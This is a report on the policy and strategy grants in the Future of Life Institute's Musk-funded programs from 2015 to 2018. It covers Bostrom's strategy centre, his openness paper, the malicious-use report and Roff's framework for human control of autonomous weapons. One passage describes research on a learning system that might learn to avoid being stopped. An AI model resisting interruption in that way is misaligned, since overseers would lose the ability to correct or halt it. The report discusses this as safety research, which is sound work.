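# Policy and strategy grants in the Future of Life Institute's Musk-funded programs, 2015 to 2018

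## Musk's pledge and how the two grant rounds worked

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a US nonprofit, founded in 2014, that works on the risks and benefits of powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence (AI). In January 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, pledged it $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. FLI then ran two open grant competitions, awarding 37 grants in 2015 and ten in 2018. Most of the money went to computer scientists. A smaller share paid for work on strategy, law, public policy and autonomous weapons, at a time when such work had few funders.

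AI governance research, the study of what governments, companies and other institutions should do about AI, was barely a field in 2015. Legal scholars wrote about liability for self-driving cars, some organisations were calling for a ban on autonomous weapons, and a few professional bodies had set up committees on AI and ethics. A later literature review, *Responsible AI Governance* (2024), dates the surge of attention to 2018 and includes only 61 studies, 19 of them empirical.

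### The conference, the letter and the pledge

FLI held its first conference from 2 to 5 January 2015 in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, paid for it. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that Tallinn had also co-founded, helped to organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists the programme's four themes: AI and the law, AI and the economy, how and when human-level AI might arrive, and the long-term future. Musk and Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), spoke on the second afternoon in a session on whether AI might come to improve itself at runaway speed. The last morning covered law and ethics, and its speakers included Heather Roff, who won a grant on autonomous weapons six months later.

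Staff from Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving, attended the conference and came away thinking that many of the prominent guests had begun to take the subject more seriously. The event also shaped who applied for grants. FLI opened the 2015 competition to researchers anywhere, but 13 of the 37 people who led funded projects are in the conference's group photograph.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), came out on 11 January. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports over 70 initial signatories, including all three founders of the AI company DeepMind. The total later passed 11,000. The short letter calls for more research on making AI systems do what people want, and it mentions law and economics only in a list of relevant disciplines.

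The policy questions are in a longer companion document of the same name, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Most of it is about computer science, but it also sets out an agenda for lawyers and political scientists. Its questions include whether lethal autonomous weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to enforce a ban on them, and what should count as "meaningful human control", the idea that people must keep a substantive, informed role in decisions to use force. On liability, Russell, Dewey and Tegmark pointed out that a carmaker whose vehicles halved the roughly 40,000 annual US road deaths might still face 20,000 lawsuits. They also proposed tests for judging any AI policy, such as whether compliance is verifiable, whether the policy reduces risk without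 stifling useful technology, and whether it can adapt. FLI copied those tests almost word for word into its call for a policy research centre.

Musk's pledge followed on 15 January. He said that leading AI researchers were saying safety mattered, and "I agree with them, so I'm today committing $10M to support research" (Siegel, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*). On the same day, CSER (2015) announced that most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy.

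### The 2015 round

FLI opened applications on 22 January, one week after the pledge, according to Galef's *January 2015 Newsletter* (2015). FLI's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) sets out the request for proposals, a public call for applications that states the topics, rules and criteria. The request offered about $6 million, the first wave of the $10 million, in two forms.

Project grants, of roughly $100,000 to $500,000, were for a small group working on one focused piece of research for up to three years. Centre grants, of roughly $500,000 to $1.5 million, were for founding a research centre that could direct research and pass money on to others. FLI invited centre proposals only on AI policy, including forecasting. A centre would have to work out which policies were worth studying, choose criteria for judging them, and determine which were best. FLI expected the last task to take up most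 of the work. The largest grants were therefore reserved for policy, although FLI expected roughly 20% of the money to go to policy overall, with 50% going to computer science, 15% to law, ethics and economics, and 15% to education.

Selection had two stages. Applicants first submitted a summary of 300 to 500 words (up to 1,000 for a centre), a draft budget and a CV by 1 March. A panel assembled by FLI screened these. Around 21 March, FLI was due to invite the more promising applicants to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages (20 for a centre) by 17 May. Outside experts reviewed the full proposals in confidence. A review panel then met in late June to decide the awards, which FLI announced on 1 July.

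Reviewers were to rate each proposal by its expected benefit per dollar and give priority to research that would still matter if AI became far more capable. FLI told applicants that a good candidate for its grants would generally be a poor candidate for funding from the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of basic research, or from a corporate laboratory.

The Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched* reported that nearly 300 applicants competed. FLI awarded 37 grants: 32 for projects, one for a centre, and four for conferences and education. The centre grant, $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge proposal led by Bostrom, was 22% of the money, close to the 20% that FLI had tentatively set aside for policy.

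FLI's totals for the round differ. The announcement gives about $7 million, FLI's *2015 Annual Report* gives $7.1 million, and a later summary, FLI's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, gives $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6,704,830. The $7.1 million figure is close to the $7.186 million that Musk and Open Philanthropy together made available, so it may be the amount available rather than the amount awarded.

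### Rules that kept the grants small

Musk's contribution to this round was capped at $6 million. According to Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), FLI had to spend the money evenly, at $2 million a year for three years. This made it nearly impossible to give away the whole sum, because applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support and generally asked for the same amount each year.

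Suppose the panel spends $300,000 of the first year's $2 million on one-year projects and the other $1.7 million on three-year projects. The three-year projects use another $1.7 million in each of the next two years. That leaves $300,000 unused in each of those years, so $600,000 of the $6 million goes unawarded. The only ways to avoid this were to stretch short projects over three years or to find money without the condition attached.

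FLI also limited overhead to 15% of a grant. Overhead is the portion a university keeps for shared costs such as buildings and administration. FLI presented the limit as good value for researchers, since a $250,000 grant on these terms could support as much research as a considerably larger federal grant. Some applicants were unsure whether they were supposed to negotiate the rate with their own institutions.

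In an email to the finalists, FLI wrote that, with so many strong applications, the final reviewers would have a reason to approve many small projects instead of a few large ones. It expected a much higher success rate for $250,000 proposals than for $500,000 ones, and another significant rise at $100,000. It urged finalists, "Please do whatever you can to lower your project's budget". Open Philanthropy summarized the advice as saying that proposals under $100,000 were more likely to win.

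The largest project grant was $342,727, well below the advertised ceiling of $500,000. The median was about $130,000, for work that often ran for two or three years, and 11 of the 32 project grants were for $100,000 or less. Roff's grant on autonomous weapons was about typical, at $136,918. That sum covers part of a researcher's time, a few workshops and some travel, but not a team, which matters when judging what the smaller policy projects produced.

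### Open Philanthropy's part in the selection

Open Philanthropy had not committed any money when the round opened, but it followed the process closely in case good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. Howie Lempel, its programme officer for global catastrophic risks, read the first-stage applications with help from Dario Amodei, an AI researcher who advised the organisation. They concluded that $6 million would leave a number of promising proposals without support. Around May, Open Philanthropy told FLI to expect at least $1 million. The final figure was $1,186,000, the amount FLI needed to fund every proposal the panel had ranked among the strongest.

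The extra money also loosened the three-year condition, because FLI could use it for shorter projects. According to Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Lempel helped design the final budgets of a number of grants and adapted some to fit the three-year period. Open Philanthropy thought that about ten projects would probably have lost some of their value without this work.

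Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second stage. Ten did, and four of those received grants. Open Philanthropy believed, but was not certain, that none of the ten would have advanced without Amodei's support, so that support may account for four of the 37 awards.

Open Philanthropy was pleased with the round overall and thought the panel had chosen well, without favouring either mainstream academics or the existing AI safety community. But its published criticisms were unusually frank for a funder writing about a partner. FLI was asking Open Philanthropy for money while advising it on the proposals, and these roles conflicted. Before the second stage, FLI used a poll of its reviewers to estimate how many high-quality proposals it had received, and shared the estimate with Open Philanthropy. When Open Philanthropy read the proposals, it found significantly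 fewer very strong ones than the estimate had implied.

Some applicants also complained that they did not know what kinds of research were eligible. Others worried about the make-up of the panel or disliked the decision to shrink the average grant to fund more projects. Lempel passed such complaints on to FLI and believed that it made most of the requested changes in communication. But busy academics had little reason to write a long application for a modest sum, especially under pressure to ask for even less, and several applicants told Open Philanthropy that they were thinking of withdrawing. They stayed in, but some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between the stages. Open Philanthropy suspected that the budget pressure had contributed, though it did not get to ask those applicants. It blamed the compressed schedule and the lack of advice from people who had run similar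 competitions in AI, and it considered FLI's reliance on volunteers somewhat risky. It also admitted its own mistake, a misunderstanding with FLI over when the grant would become public.

Some of the people involved also had personal ties to one another. Daniel Dewey, who did much of the competition's administrative work, was a research fellow at FHI, whose director won the centre grant. Dewey was also a friend and former colleague of Nick Beckstead, who helped Open Philanthropy decide to contribute. Five applicants had links to FHI. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this, and outside reviewers scored the full proposals, so the ties are not evidence that anyone steered an award. They reflect how few people then worked on the subject, and the competition would have lost much of its expertise if it had excluded everyone with a connection.

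### The 2018 round

FLI published its second call on 20 December 2017. It wrote in its *2018 International AI Safety Grants Competition* (2017) that many more institutions and potential funders had by then entered AI safety, but that most concentrated on fairly near-term problems. FLI therefore restricted the round to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that can outperform humans on all cognitive tasks, or learn to. Applicants had to address AGI directly or explain why their work was a necessary step towards making it safe.

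Under the restriction, a policy researcher who wanted to study liability for present-day robots, or weapons already in service, would have had to link the work to AGI. FLI also dropped the centre grants and offered only project grants of about $50,000 to $400,000. It expected roughly 70% of the money to go to computer science and closely related technical fields, and the other 30% to economics, law, ethics, sociology, policy, education and outreach combined. The 2015 call had tentatively allotted 50% to everything outside computer science.

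The procedure was much the same, with short proposals due in February 2018, full ones in May, and confidential review by outside experts. FLI added a warning against "fishing for money", meaning repackaging an existing research programme to fit the call. Conn (2018) announced the ten winners on 25 July in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*. Two were clearly about governance: Allan Dafoe's Governance of AI Programme and The Anh Han's study of safety agreements in an AI race.

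The table compares the two rounds. The 2018 application figures come from the Future of Life Institute's *2018 Annual Report* (2019), and the totals are sums of the individual awards.

| | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | nearly 300 | 181 |
| Amount requested | $105 million | $47 million |
| Awards | 37 | 10 |
| Share of applicants funded | about 12% | about 6% |
| Total of listed awards | $6,704,830 | $2,000,036 |
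| Largest award | $1,500,000 | $276,000 (two awards) |
| Smallest award | $20,000 | $78,289 |

Applicants were about half as likely to win a grant in 2018 as in 2015, but the typical grant was larger. The median 2018 award was a little over $220,000. Conn confirmed that both rounds drew on Musk's original pledge. Together they did not use all of it, but no third round followed.

### Payment through a donor-advised fund

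In both rounds, FLI chose the grantees and a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation paid them. A donor-advised fund is a charitable account held by a sponsoring charity, which pays out grants on the advice of the donor or an adviser. FLI collected the applications, had experts review them and advised the fund on what to pay. The fund sent the money to each researcher's institution, and FLI and the fund then monitored progress through the grantees' reports. Researchers dealt mainly with FLI, while their universities' grants offices dealt mainly with the fund.

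Because of this arrangement, FLI's lists carry the heading "Amount Recommended". The figures are what FLI advised the fund to pay over the whole life of a grant, and a grantee may have received less. In the first round, each grant that FLI called multi-year was a series of one-year grants, which grantees told Open Philanthropy made it harder to plan work and hire staff. Continued payment also depended on results. For the 2018 round, FLI told applicants that a committee would review each project every year and would probably end some grants, cut others and offer more money to a few.

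### Which grants count as policy and strategy

In this report, a policy and strategy grant is one whose main output concerns what governments, firms or funders should do about AI, rather than how to build AI systems. The applicant's department does not matter, so a computer scientist's project to draft rules for regulators counts, but a philosopher's project to design moral rules for a robot does not.

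Some projects are hard to classify. Katja Grace's AI Impacts project ($49,310) set out to estimate when human-level AI might arrive and whether progress would come in jumps. Although forecasts don't recommend policies, this report counts the project because Grace chose questions for their use to decision-makers and FLI's own call for proposals had treated forecasting as part of AI policy. The report leaves out Michael Wellman's study of AI in the financial system ($200,000). Wellman, at the University of Michigan, meant the results to inform market rules and regulation, but most of the proposed work was a framework for automated trading and simulations of how trading algorithms affect markets. A broader definition could reasonably include it. Open Philanthropy counted six policy and strategy projects in the 2015 round without naming them, so it may have used a different definition.

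A grant's additionality is the amount of work or money that would not have existed without it. If a $100,000 project had a 40% chance of raising the same sum elsewhere, the grant added $60,000 to its funding on average. Nobody knows such odds precisely. Open Philanthropy thought the proposals it funded were very unlikely to have won anything in this competition otherwise, because Musk's contribution was capped. It also thought it fairly likely that some of the round's projects would have found funding elsewhere. Its $1.186 million could therefore have increased the round's funding by nearly that full amount while increasing total funding for the research by less.

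## The $1.5 million grant for an Oxford-Cambridge AI strategy centre

Bostrom's $1.5 million grant, the largest award of either round, funded the Strategic Artificial Intelligence Research Centre, a joint venture between FHI in Oxford and CSER in Cambridge.

### The proposal

The public summary of the application, in the Future of Life Institute's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy*, is only 190 words long. The applicants proposed to develop policies that governments, industry leaders and others could enact to reduce the risks of AI and increase its benefits in the longer term. They had in mind future systems that would exceed human abilities in most fields.

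The applicants argued that work on AI safety strategies had to start well before broadly superhuman AI became feasible, because the strategies might take decades to put into practice. With powerful technologies such as nuclear fission, they wrote, policy had often come after the technology was in use, and catastrophic risks had followed. They expected danger both from "bad actors", such as irresponsible governments, and from the unprecedented power of AI itself. They promised to test policies as well as devise them, but did not explain how they would do so before the technology existed.

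The universities described the grant more broadly than the summary sent to FLI, which does not mention technical work. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) describes it as £1 million for "policy and technical research", which would make FHI the world's largest research institute working on smarter-than-human AI. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk used the same phrase, "policy and technical research". So the partners planned from the start to spend some of the money on technical work.

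FLI published neither a budget nor a term for the grant. The three-year condition on Musk's money suggests that it ran until about 2018.

### Staff and money

FHI began recruiting five months after the award. *Job openings on AI and xrisk at FHI* (Sandberg, 2015) advertised three research fellowships at the centre. One was for a technical researcher to work on the "control problem" of designing AI systems that do what their designers intend. Another was for a policy researcher, perhaps an economist or political scientist. The third was for a strategist who could judge which future technologies might affect AI development.

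The Future of Humanity Institute (2016) reported that by the summer the centre had two new fellows, Jan Leike in machine learning and Miles Brundage in policy. Leike soon moved to DeepMind, keeping only an associate's position at FHI. FHI did not report in its 2016 and 2017 updates who, if anyone, took the strategy post.

Less is known about Cambridge's role. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), who ran CSER, wrote in *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge* that CSER would recruit a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the following spring, but he did not say which grant would pay for the post.

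Neither university published how they divided the money. Sandberg (2024), one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that FHI researchers received $1.8 million in the round. That total includes two smaller grants, to Owen Cotton-Barratt and Owain Evans, so Sandberg probably counted the whole $1.5 million as FHI's, including whatever went to Cambridge.

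The share of the grant for technical work is also unpublished, and the research posts are the best guide to it. One of the three advertised fellowships was technical, as was one of the two appointments that FHI announced. That suggests technical work accounted for a third to a half of the research salaries in Oxford, or less if FHI did not replace Leike.

The grant was large for FHI but did not dominate its finances. Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's annual income and annual spending at about £1 million each. If the £1 million grant lasted three years and all of it stayed in Oxford, it would have covered about a third of that spending, or about a sixth if Cambridge took half. FHI also had a €2 million award from the European Research Council (ERC) and money from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity. According to FHI's *Annual Review 2016*, the institute grew by a third that year,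 to around 24 people including associates and support staff. Leike and Brundage were among several new researchers that year.

FHI was a slightly odd choice for the round's main policy award. Open Philanthropy noted that FHI had relatively little experience of policy analysis and advocacy, and that its junior researchers worked without much guidance from senior ones. But Open Philanthropy knew of no other group with a comparable record on the strategic questions that advanced AI raises.

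### Which work the grant paid for

FLI's project page, *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), lists three publications, two workshops and eight projects in progress. Both workshops were in Oxford. One was a week on the control problem with ten visitors from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that works on technical AI safety. The other was a four-day meeting with CSER on international governance, surveillance and how to classify risks.

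The list is generous, because it includes work by people who had other funding. One of the three publications is *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Stuart Armstrong of FHI and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind. It concerns reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. If engineers repeatedly stop a robot near a staircase, the robot may learn to avoid staircases, or even to avoid being stopped. Armstrong and Orseau explored how to interrupt certain learning systems repeatedly without affecting what they learn. More than 100 media articles mentioned the paper. But Orseau worked for DeepMind. Pickles notes in *How Oxford and Google DeepMind are making artificial intelligence safer* that Armstrong held a fellowship named after another donor, Alexander Tamas. The grant may have contributed to the paper, but it probably did not pay for most of it.

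Another listed publication was a draft by the philosopher Toby Ord. It drew lessons for AI from the making of the atomic bomb, including from how scientists handled secrecy and how rival states competed. FHI still described it as forthcoming at the end of 2016.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) comes first on FLI's list, with a note on how its topics match those in the grant application, but its connection to the grant is looser than the listing suggests. The 2016 version thanks colleagues but names no funder. The version published in *Global Policy* in 2017 has a funding note, added two years later, that credits only the ERC. Bostrom also finished the paper in April 2016, around the time the centre was making its first appointments. The paper does what the application proposed, but the ERC may have paid for Bostrom's time.

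The best-documented product of the grant, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), came out after FLI compiled its list. The report acknowledges partial support from an FLI grant but doesn't specify which one, and some of its 26 authors had links to other FLI projects. However, it grew out of a February 2017 workshop that FHI had described as the centre's own. Its lead author, Brundage, was the centre's policy fellow, and its second author, Shahar Avin, worked at CSER.

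### Bostrom's argument about openness

Musk and others founded OpenAI a few months before Bostrom finished the paper. Bostrom quoted Musk's argument that the best defence against the misuse of AI was to give as many people as possible access to it. He accepted part of this argument but reached a more sceptical conclusion. FLI counted the paper among the results of Musk's donation.

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code and publishing algorithms and ideas as soon as practicable. He also considered openness about safety techniques, capabilities and goals, because a developer can be open about some of these and not others.

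He found little to object to in the short-run effects of releasing code. Code costs almost nothing to copy, so releasing it lets more people benefit, though the gain would be small because AI companies already published so much.

Over several years, the effect of openness on progress is less clear, because a company that has to give away its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. It would still have some reasons to invest, since research helps its staff understand other people's work, inventors keep a head start while rivals copy them, and talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish. Bostrom could not tell whether requiring everyone to be open would speed up or slow progress. He thought a single laboratory choosing to be more open would probably speed it up, especially in theoretical work. Faster progress seemed good to him on this timescale, despite his concerns about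 weapons, surveillance and jobs.

For the long run, he judged openness by its effect on the control problem and on what he called the political problem, which is how to ensure that whoever controls very advanced AI uses it for the common good.

Bostrom's main worry was that openness would make the race to build such AI closer. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so the leader's advantage shrinks. He gave the example of a control mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead could do this work and stay ahead, but one with a two-month lead would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. The same applies to any safety measure that makes a system less effective, such as by making it run a hundred times slower. The more developers there are near the front, the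 more likely at least one of them will go ahead without safeguards.

Bostrom agreed with Musk that openness would make it harder for a small group to keep the benefits of AI for itself. But he thought openness would also make a "singleton" less likely. This is his term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which might be democratic or serve narrow interests. A singleton could solve problems that need worldwide coordination. Bostrom argued that if some future technology made it cheap to engineer a devastating microbe and very expensive to defend against one, someone in a world of many independent powers would eventually release one.

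He also doubted that many competing AI systems would keep one another in check. Systems built from the same public code might share the same flaw, and a balance of power among them might not help people. He pointed out that many humans competed with one another in prehistory, and this did little to help the other hominid species.

Other effects favoured openness. Outsiders could check systems for dangers that the developers had missed. This scrutiny might help safety research more than other research, because developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, which they can measure. Openness might also bring the benefits of AI sooner, which matters a lot if the aim is to help people alive today, since almost 1% of them die each year. If future generations matter equally, the speed is much less important, because humanity's survival outweighs a few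 years' delay.

Bostrom therefore gave a different answer for each kind of openness:

| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risks | Good, provided that little other sensitive information leaks out |
| Values, goals and governance | Generally good, because it builds trust and makes rivals more willing to cooperate |
| Capabilities and expected progress | Mixed: it helps society prepare but may intensify the race |
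| Science and source code | Good in the near term, but risky close to the arrival of very advanced AI |

The last row suggests a compromise in which developers publish now and stop when the technology becomes dangerous. Bostrom thought this might work, because anything released early would have spread by then. But a developer that can stop sharing whenever it likes has not made a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI, and that promise was one of the main reasons for wanting openness.

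He called his conclusions tentative, and they give the direction of each effect but not its size. A long lead in the race makes the world safer only if the leading developer uses it to be careful, and a company under commercial pressure might use it to earn more money instead.

Safety researchers disagreed on the question. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016), an analysis by one of FLI's co-founders, called the fear of concentrating the power to create AGI justified. At the centre, Brundage began working on the problem with a mathematical model of how competing developers would behave.

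The debate has since shifted to whether companies should let anyone download their trained models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) found no commonly adopted standard for when or how to release advanced models this way. It recommends several levels of release, depending on how safe a developer has shown its model to be. Bostrom had also treated openness as a matter of degree, though he wrote about code and research rather than trained models.

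### The report on malicious use

Brundage and colleagues addressed the application's concern with "bad actors", but with a much shorter time horizon. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and left out accidents, unemployment and races between developers.

Their central argument was that AI could reduce the labour needed for effective attacks. A criminal who sends the same fraudulent email to a million people fools few of them. Spear phishing, in which the attacker researches one person and writes a convincing message for them, works better but takes more labour. If AI can do the research and writing, an attacker no longer has to choose between scale and effectiveness. More people can then carry out such attacks, more often and against more targets.

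*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also predicted that AI would make new attacks possible, such as imitating someone's voice or directing a swarm of thousands of tiny drones, and that attacks would become more precise and harder to trace. Besides computer security and physical attacks, it covered political threats, including mass surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked videos. It described these threats as greatest in authoritarian states but said they could also make truthful public debate harder in democracies.

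The report makes four main recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should let the risk of misuse influence what they study and warn the relevant people when they can foresee harm. The field should borrow methods from areas with more experience of such problems, especially computer security. More kinds of experts and affected groups should join the discussion.

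On Bostrom's subject, the authors also proposed that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks before they publish, and that developers consider licensing access to a system centrally instead of releasing it. These ideas were more practical than anything in Bostrom's paper, but the authors offered them only as topics for more research. They did not settle whether attackers or defenders would have the advantage in the long run, and they still disagreed on many points.

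This fell short of the policies for governments to enact that the application had promised. FLI later added to the page by Kumar an interview with Jade Leung, a researcher in the governance programme that grew out of the centre. Leung said the team did not yet have "sufficiently robust and concrete policy recommendations" for the near term. Much of its work was still about framing the questions. Leung's answer was reasonable given how little anyone knew, but it suggests that the application had promised too much.

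### What became of the centre

The centre soon lost its separate identity. The Future of Humanity Institute (2017) still mentioned it in its update for the first quarter of 2017. Its next update, *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017), does not mention the centre, though it describes Brundage's work in some detail, including a career guide to AI policy and the start of a paper on enforceable safety agreements.

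FLI describes the Governance of AI Program as having evolved from the strategy centre. In 2016 Carrick Flynn, a project manager at FHI, and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, set up a research group on the global politics of AI, which FLI lists among the centre's projects. Dafoe moved to FHI in 2017 and started the programme, which left Oxford in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). GovAI lists *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* among its own research, although Bostrom finished the paper before the programme existed.

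Sandberg instead credits Dafoe with leading FHI's move into governance, and mentions the strategy centre only in passing, as one of several AI projects that began around the same time. The accounts are compatible, since the centre could have led to a programme that became substantial only because of Dafoe. But FLI had an interest in presenting the programme as a result of its grant.

A much larger award in Cambridge soon overshadowed the centre. In December 2015 the Leverhulme Trust gave the university £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which also had branches in Oxford, London and Berkeley. Ó hÉigeartaigh had developed the proposal at CSER and expected the new centre to work closely with the FLI-funded one. FLI lists setting up the Leverhulme centre among the strategy centre's projects, but the trust announced its award only five months after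 FLI's, so the application was probably well under way when FLI announced its grant. CSER and the Leverhulme centre later created a joint programme on the long-term effects of AI, called AI: Futures and Responsibility.

FHI kept growing for several years, helped by two large grants from Open Philanthropy, and peaked at about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic. By then, administration was a bigger problem than money. According to Sandberg, Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had too little administrative capacity to hire people quickly, so much of the larger grant went unspent. FHI staff joked about a unit of work called "the Oxford", equal to the 308 emails it had once taken to get a small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it.

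In 2020 the faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising, and many researchers left. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy but acknowledges that his history is not impartial.

### A new institution or money for an old one?

FLI's call was for centres that would fund others as well as do research, but the strategy centre was closer to a project inside an existing institute. Bostrom directed both the centre and FHI, the centre's advertised fellows worked at FHI, and FLI's list of the centre's work includes no grants to outside groups. Oxford announced the award as a way for FHI to expand. FHI stopped mentioning the centre in its updates years before the institute closed. GovAI survived the closure because it had already left the university.

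It is still reasonable to argue that the grant started something lasting. FHI itself began in 2005 with a seed grant that paid for a few people for three years, according to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, and few people would have called it an institution then. The FLI grant paid for dedicated posts in AI policy and strategy when hardly any existed. It also brought Oxford and Cambridge researchers together on a widely supported report, and three of its authors, Dafoe, Flynn and Ben Garfinkel, were in the governance programme's early team.

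It is hard to judge how much of this would have happened without the grant. Bostrom would almost certainly have written about openness anyway, since he had other funding and an obvious interest in the subject. Brundage's position is more likely to have depended on the grant. Early in 2017, before Open Philanthropy's first large grant, FHI had about £327,000 in unrestricted reserves, enough for roughly four months of spending. Most of its other income came from academic grants, which were irregular and hard to predict. FHI could perhaps have paid for a policy researcher in 2016, but it would have had to draw on a small reserve or wait for another funder.

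## The grant on human control of autonomous weapons

Heather Roff's grant of $136,918 was less than a tenth the size of Bostrom's and dealt with weapons that armies already had or might soon acquire. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Roff taught international studies at the University of Denver when she won the grant. She partnered with Article 36, a British nonprofit that works on the development and use of weapons and helped found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

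According to the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons, Artificial Intelligence and Meaningful Human Control*, many governments and organisations were saying that autonomous weapons needed meaningful human control, but nobody had settled what counts as control or what makes it meaningful. Roff planned to develop a conceptual framework with computer scientists, roboticists, ethicists, lawyers and diplomats. She also promised a free public dataset of semi-autonomous weapons to show which functions were already automatic and how people kept control of them. Article 36 would take the results to diplomats.

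The phrase "meaningful human control" was already popular before the grant. Roff later recalled in *Magnifying human confusion*, an essay for the university ethics centre CERL, that Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, coined it in 2013 and that the two of them began working on it together in 2014. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, held a meeting on the concept in May 2014, which contributed to its 2015 publication *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. According to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, Austria, Croatia, Germany, Norway and Switzerland strongly supported human control over individual attacks at an early round of UN talks.

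Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of weapons. Article 36 noted in *Future of Life Institute funding study of meaningful human control* that the concept had featured prominently in states' statements at the April 2015 session. That session took place more than two months before FLI announced the grant, so the money could add detail to a concept states were already discussing.

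### The argument of the 2016 briefing paper

Roff and Moyes (2016) addressed *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* to delegates at the April 2016 session. They began from the premises that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, is not really in control.

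To work out what more is necessary, Roff and Moyes asked what gives people control over any technology. They treated a tool as a way of turning a person's intention into an outcome in a particular setting. The person therefore has to understand the intended outcome, the tool and the setting, and be able to act on that understanding. This gave them four elements of control:

- **Predictable, reliable and transparent technology.** The weapon should work as its users expect, fail safely, and let operators find out why it did something.
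- **Accurate information.** Users should know what they are trying to achieve, how the weapon works and what is around it.
- **Timely action.** A human should start the weapon while the information behind the decision is still current, and there should be a way to intervene.
- **Accountability.** Identifiable people should answer for the results, and should know this in advance.

Roff and Moyes did not regard the list as definitive. They applied it to three stages of war. Before a conflict, designers, buyers and trainers have to build in control and limit where armies may use a weapon. During the fighting, commanders have to weigh the likely effects of each attack. Afterwards, there has to be a way to hold someone responsible.

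The argument depends mainly on the middle stage, where its basis is legal. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions to protect civilians. Roff and Moyes inferred that the drafters expected humans to make this judgement for each attack. On their reading, a general who approves a whole campaign does not meet the requirement, because the judgement belongs at the tactical level, where someone can know the target and its surroundings. An autonomous weapon therefore must not move from one attack to the next without a human order.

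Roff and Moyes acknowledged a gap in this reasoning, since the law does not limit how large an attack can be. One attack can involve many shots at many targets, and no rule fixes how far apart the targets may be or how long the attack may last. If an army called a week of strikes across a province a single attack, one human decision at the start might satisfy the law. Roff and Moyes saw this as a reason for their principle. They argued that autonomy would encourage armies to stretch the word "attack", and that preventing this would take a separate requirement of human control, not just a promise to obey existing law. But a government that wanted a broad definition of an attack would probably also want a loose definition of control.

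They advised treating autonomous weapons as tools, not agents, when assigning responsibility. Commanders are already responsible for crimes they order and for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of subordinates under their effective control. States could apply this framework to autonomous weapons and, where it fell short, develop related ideas such as recklessness or dereliction of duty. Roff had compared advanced autonomous weapons to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. A handler who fails to train the animal properly can be at fault, even though the animal acts on its own.

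### A weapon that passes and one that fails

Roff and Moyes did not grade individual weapons, so the two cases below only illustrate their test. One is a gun that protects a military base by automatically shooting down incoming rockets and mortar shells, as the US counter-rocket system does. The other is an imaginary armed aircraft that patrols a region for two days, attacks any vehicle it classifies as military, and changes its classifications as it learns.

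| Element | Base-defence gun | Roaming aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Reacts to a narrow class of objects that crews can test it on | Learns in flight, so earlier tests may no longer describe it |
| Information | The crew knows the site and which aircraft are nearby | The commander does not know where it will strike or who will be there |
| Timely action | The crew switches it on when a threat is likely and can stop it | The launch order may be two days old when it strikes |
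| Accountability | The officer in charge can foresee what it will do | The commander can be named but could not foresee each strike |

The gun passes even though it fires too quickly for anyone to approve each shot. It would fail if the crew did not understand what it reacts to, or left it running while friendly aircraft were landing. The aircraft fails on every element and also moves between attacks without new orders.

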